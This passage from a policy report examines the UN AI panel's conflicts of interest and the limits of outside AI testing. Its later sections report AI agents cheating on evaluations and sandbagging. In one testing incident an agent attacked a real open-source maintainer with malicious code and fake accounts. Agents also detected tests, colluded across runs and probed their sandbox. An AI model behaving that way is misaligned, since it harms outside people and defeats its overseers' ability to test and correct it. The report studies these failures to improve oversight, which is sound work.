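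The five researchers think the panel gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm existing systems do to disadvantaged people. They also think its priorities resemble the research interests of its best-known members. Salvaggio goes further and argues that the panel's attempt to sound neutral is political, because it hides who makes the decisions. No choice of topics would satisfy everyone, but publishing the reasons for the choice would at least let readers judge it.

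Virginia Dignum and her co-authors disclose that she served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so simple hostility is an unlikely motive for her criticism of it. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosures are short notes, and Tucker and colleagues want similar ones for the panel's members.

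### What rules has the panel adopted since?

The United Nations requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026) reports in the newsletter article *One Expert, Many Seats* that officials also assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including having members step aside from particular decisions. By early December 2026, the panel appeared to have published neither its members' declarations of interests nor a full set of procedures.

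If so, the panel manages conflicts more actively than Tucker and colleagues could tell in July. Outsiders still don't know who has to step aside or from what. Ahmed says the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after he reported on the panel's ties to AI companies' funders. Secrecy makes it harder to show that no one changed a finding because of a conflict of interest, though a conflict alone doesn't prove that anyone did.

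According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while a committee of the climate panel reviews its own experts' declarations in confidence. The climate panel adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, after an outside review that followed a mistaken claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. The AI panel could still improve its rules before its first full report in 2027.

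Bengio's appointments show why declaring interests for a single role may not be enough. He co-chairs the UN panel, leads the *International AI Safety Report*, belongs to the EU's scientific panel, and joined the advisory board of a research-funding programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Kahl reports that this programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but didn't answer a question about how board members declare interests or step aside. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Each appointment is easy to defend, but governments that consult several of these bodies may be hearing the same expert more than once.

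The EU set stricter entry rules for its panel, whose warnings can lead to an investigation of a developer. Members can't work for or have a contract with an AI provider. They have to update their declarations of interest when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who break the rules. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that even careful management of conflicts of interest would fail because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and universities. It also warned that developers could overturn decisions in court if the experts behind them weren't impartial, as had happened in a case about medicines.

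### How far does industry shape AI research?

Excluding company employees from a panel would not remove industry's influence, because companies also fund universities and hire from them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found in *Science* that about 70 percent of new PhD graduates in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

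There is some evidence that company money affects what researchers study. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed a large collection of AI papers and found that companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on the social and ethical effects of AI and on uses in fields such as health. The study doesn't show that company money changed anyone's mind, since researchers who already prefer large models have good reason to join companies that can afford them.

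Companies can also influence how employees describe their results. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Employees who sit on a scientific panel as individuals may feel similar pressure because they still work for the company.

Research on tobacco provides evidence that industry ties change the conclusions of scientific reviews. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Like scientific panels, these articles summarised other people's research. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. Differences in the quality of the articles didn't explain the gap.

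Nobody appears to have run a similar test on reviews of AI risk, and the bias might not always be in the same direction. A tobacco company gained only from doubt about harm, whereas an AI developer may want the public to think its models are safe but also wants investors to think they are extremely powerful. A panel that relied on the industry could understate some dangers and exaggerate how quickly AI is improving.

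### Can a panel use industry scientists safely?

Supporters of including industry scientists reply that nobody else has the same knowledge. An academic who has never trained a frontier model may not know which published test results are misleading or which safeguards engineers can build. An independent panel without that experience could therefore reach the wrong conclusions.

The ozone treaty gives this reply some support. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), attributes much of the treaty's success to panels that assessed alternatives to the banned chemicals. Many members were engineers from companies that used those chemicals. They knew which uses could stop quickly, and their reports helped governments set tighter limits. However, these engineers mostly judged practical substitutes, while separate panels assessed the damage to the ozone layer. Many of their employers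 also gained from finding a solution. An AI developer's employee who judges whether a model is too dangerous to release may have no such incentive.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is a weak safeguard on its own. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from assessing AI safety, but the result supports Tucker and colleagues, who want recusal rules and a standing committee on conflicts as well as published declarations.

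A panel can also use the knowledge of experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide its conclusions. The World Health Organization's cancer agency invites such experts to some of its meetings, where they can answer questions but don't draft the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final classification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something similar for AI, with an industry advisory council and no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. The UN instead included company employees as full members of its panel, so it depends more on recusal.

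Recusal works best when a conflict of interest is narrow. A scientist at one company can step aside while colleagues discuss that company's latest model. Recusal is much harder for a chapter on whether all developers need outside audits, because the outcome would affect every employer in the industry. The cancer agency's method seems safer for such chapters.

### Has an AI assessment changed a policy yet?

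A scientific panel has probably influenced a decision when a government cites the panel's report in reviewing a policy and then changes the policy, as Britain did with its climate target. On 8 October 2018, the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. A week later, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's legal target, an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gases, in light of the report. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament adopted it in June 2019. Other pressures, including street protests, also mattered.

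No government decision can yet be traced to the UN's AI panel in this way. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes several initiatives that António Guterres announced at the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI. The panel had published its report on 1 July. Officials are unlikely to have designed a global fund in five days, so the report probably helped to justify plans they already had.

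The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September, months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems, though it didn't predict a severe loss of control. One member, Qinghua Lu, suggested adapting incident reporting and independent scrutiny from aviation and medicine. Eight days after the announcement, six companies signed the White House accord, which includes outside auditors.

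The White House already knew about the break-ins, which gave it reason enough to act, and the US government had voted against appointing the panel's members. This explains the accord more simply than the brief's influence does, although the order of events is consistent with either. The brief does show that the panel can respond far faster than the IPCC, but the panel had to do less checking to achieve this. It released the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

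Governments gave the *International AI Safety Report* a more deliberate route to officials. The advisers whom countries nominate are also supposed to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's membership notice for the report. Individual scientists can also carry ideas to policymakers. While leading the report, Bengio chaired a group that drafted technical safeguards for the EU's code of practice. The report may have influenced policy most through his dual role, but that role makes its own effect almost impossible to separate from his.

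California is the clearest example of expert advice shaping an AI law, though the experts weren't an international panel. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked leading academics to study how the state should govern frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include such duties, and the legislature credited the group in the law's findings. Wiener had wanted several of these measures before the experts wrote anything, so their work may have mattered mostly because it showed which version the governor would sign. The legislature didn't adopt mandatory audits, even though the group had stressed the value of outside verification.

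The Californian experts had advantages that the UN panel lacks. A governor who could sign or veto a bill had requested their advice, the legislature was about to act, and they could recommend policies. The UN panel can't make recommendations, but the General Assembly could give its findings a fixed place in a decision, as the ozone treaty does. The 2027 dialogue will be an early test, because its chairs are supposed to look for common understandings among governments. If governments accept a finding there that some of them had disputed, and change a law or a budget because of it, the panel will have evidence of influence that doesn't depend on timing alone.

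## Whether outsiders can measure the risks

An independent scientific panel whose advice governments follow can still give bad advice if the tests it relies on are poor. Auditors and regulators rely on the same kinds of test. Critics of independent assessment can therefore object, without questioning anyone's motives, that researchers may not yet know how to test AI systems well enough for outsiders to judge them reliably.

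In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic".

Weak testing methods are a problem for developers' own tests too. If a model can recognise an outsider's test, it can probably recognise the developer's. A developer knows how it trained the model and how customers use it, which helps its staff choose tests and interpret the results. But it also has an interest in the results, and that interest can affect them more easily when the methods are less settled. Weak methods are therefore a poor reason to rely on the companies' verdicts instead.

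### Why tests of AI can mislead

The UN panel found that companies design most of the tests of their own models. Small choices in a test's design can change the result. For example, testers usually limit how much computing power an agent can use on a task. *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of publications, includes a finding that raising these limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could get one by setting a low limit, without falsifying anything.

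A model may also have been trained on the answers to a test, because developers use huge collections of text that can include published test questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new school maths problems to match a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did almost as well. Testers can keep their questions secret, but a question becomes much less useful once a developer has trained a model on it.

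Other tests become too easy, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did before the company dropped its pledge to pause. A test that every leading model passes cannot show which models are dangerous.

Deception can raise or lower a model's scores. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a game the institute organised in 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones.

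To deliberately mislead its testers, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. The United Nations panel warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results "that would favour their continued operation". The computers used for testing can also reveal who the testers are. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

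Agents that work for hours or days make all these problems worse. Each run costs more, so testers can afford fewer of them, and a dangerous action may come only after hundreds of harmless ones. Besides measuring what an agent can do, testers have to find out what it will do when it has the opportunity, which UK AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem".

### What 300 clean trials can prove

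Suppose an outside tester gives an agent 300 tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the agent's true rate of dangerous failures were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be even smaller, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

When a test finds no failures, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure. Even a rate just under 1 percent could be unacceptable, because an AI agent given a million tasks a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day.

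The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing on a given task, the 300 trials would contain only 30 independent pieces of evidence. The tester could then say only that the failure rate was below about 10 percent.

It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises all 300, the clean record shows only how it behaves in tests. Its failure rate in real use could be 1 percent or 100 percent. Another 3,000 trials would not help, because the agent would recognise those too.

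Car makers have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was in a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions as the cars were driven. An equivalent check on an AI agent would use records of its real work, and the developer holds most of those.

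Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, undermines clean results much more than bad ones. If an agent attacks someone during a test, the tester has learned that such an attack can happen, no matter how many earlier runs were clean.

### What each kind of access reveals

Someone who can only use the public version of a model can look for failures that customers might encounter, including ways around the safeguards. Outside testers have been good at this. According to the UK government, UK AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, found that the safeguards of every system tested could be bypassed in some way. The government also reported progress, with the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rising from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

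When a public model refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. The developer's publications may not settle the question because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, they rarely give the exact conditions of a test.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what behaviour they block. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in simulations with its hacking filters turned off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Because the filters are designed to block such attacks, ordinary users might never have seen this behaviour, and the result does not show how often the released product would cause harm.

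Access to a model's internals can help explain why it did something. The most readable part is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, but developers often show customers only a summary of it. Researchers can also examine or alter the calculations inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic's staff weakened internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. An outsider with only public access could not have run that experiment. Even with full access, researchers can so far interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, and a written chain of thought may not match the process that produced the answer.

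Company records contain evidence of past incidents. Anthropic first searched for break-ins by its models in about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model did and wrote, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

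The fourth incident came to light before METR had examined anything. Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to expose a gap in Anthropic's own search. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, a test by UK AISI exposed a serious danger and also put members of the public at risk. The institute had asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, as was then common in such tests.

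In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found that the actions caused no harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

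The outside testers had found behaviour more severe than they expected and than Anthropic's published assessment suggested. In the model's system card, corrected on 25 June, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "very low". The incident took place without the usual safeguards, so it does not prove that rating wrong. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, the company had also concluded in April that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", a claim whose reliability depends on the tests behind it.

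The institute made mistakes of its own. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had not set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the agents believe that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden approach in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. Faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behavior, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

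The 122 runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Treating each run as a separate trial would therefore have overestimated how much the test had established.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). A government that gives more outsiders access to models without safeguards will have to make sure they all take such precautions.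 Private testing has the same problem, since all four incidents Anthropic found in its own records came from tests that one of its partners had built.

### Did newer models improve, or notice the test?

The institute and Anthropic both published analyses of the incident on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report, describes a simulation that recreated the worst case. Agents on long tasks keep a running summary of their work, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

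With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so testers who had only asked the model what was right would usually have got reassuring answers. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They think it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", because its bad arguments always supported continuing the attack.

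The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
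| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models, which look far safer than Mythos 5, had better values or were better at spotting tests of their alignment. In only 2 percent of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested. The newer models did so much more often.

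Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its score of 32 percent hard to interpret. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation.

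Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. After examining the eight less serious runs, the company suggested that they involved a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions made its current course seem approved (quoted in Deutscher, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, 2026).

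Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in the newer models, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic is better placed to know because it trained them, but it also benefits if people believe the explanation. The institute says it lacked the information about training that it needed to answer confidently. An outsider with that information could compare versions trained with and without the new methods, and check whether the improvement remained when the models did not suspect a test.

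The two analyses agree on most other points, but that agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the teams shared findings as they worked. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

In December, the institute reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical for AI safety".

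Frequent suspicion of a test would make the earlier example much less informative. If the agent considered that it might be in a test in 96 percent of the 300 trials, only 12 trials would remain in which it had not raised the possibility. A tester who trusted only those 12, and saw no failures in them, could conclude that the failure rate was below about 22 percent, instead of below 1 percent. That bound may be too high, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, or too low, since a model could recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought.

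### What outsiders can establish, and where access would help

Outsiders are in a much better position to answer some questions than others.

| Question | What outsiders can establish now | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Yes, if they get it to do so; failing to get it to proves less | Versions without safeguards and more computing power make a negative result stronger |
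| Can people get around the safeguards? | Often yes, by finding a way | Details of the filters speed up the search, but can't prove that no way remains |
| Has the model already caused an incident? | Mostly what the company reports or a victim notices | Complete logs would settle many cases |
| Why does a new model behave better in tests? | Usually only a plausible explanation | Training records and internals would let them test the explanation |
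| How will it behave when it doesn't suspect a test? | Very little with confidence | Records of real use would help, but can't cover situations that haven't arisen |

Giving outsiders more access would help most with investigating past incidents, because the evidence already exists and they only need permission to examine it. It would help least with predicting rare failures in new situations, which developers can't do reliably even though they have the logs, the training records and the models themselves.

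An outside tester who can't measure a risk can still check whether a developer has claimed more than its evidence supports. If the developer calls a risk very low, the tester can ask how many trials support the claim, how often the model's output referred to a possible test, and what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion. If the developer has no good answers, the tester can report that the evidence is insufficient. A regulator would then have to decide whether the model may be released anyway.
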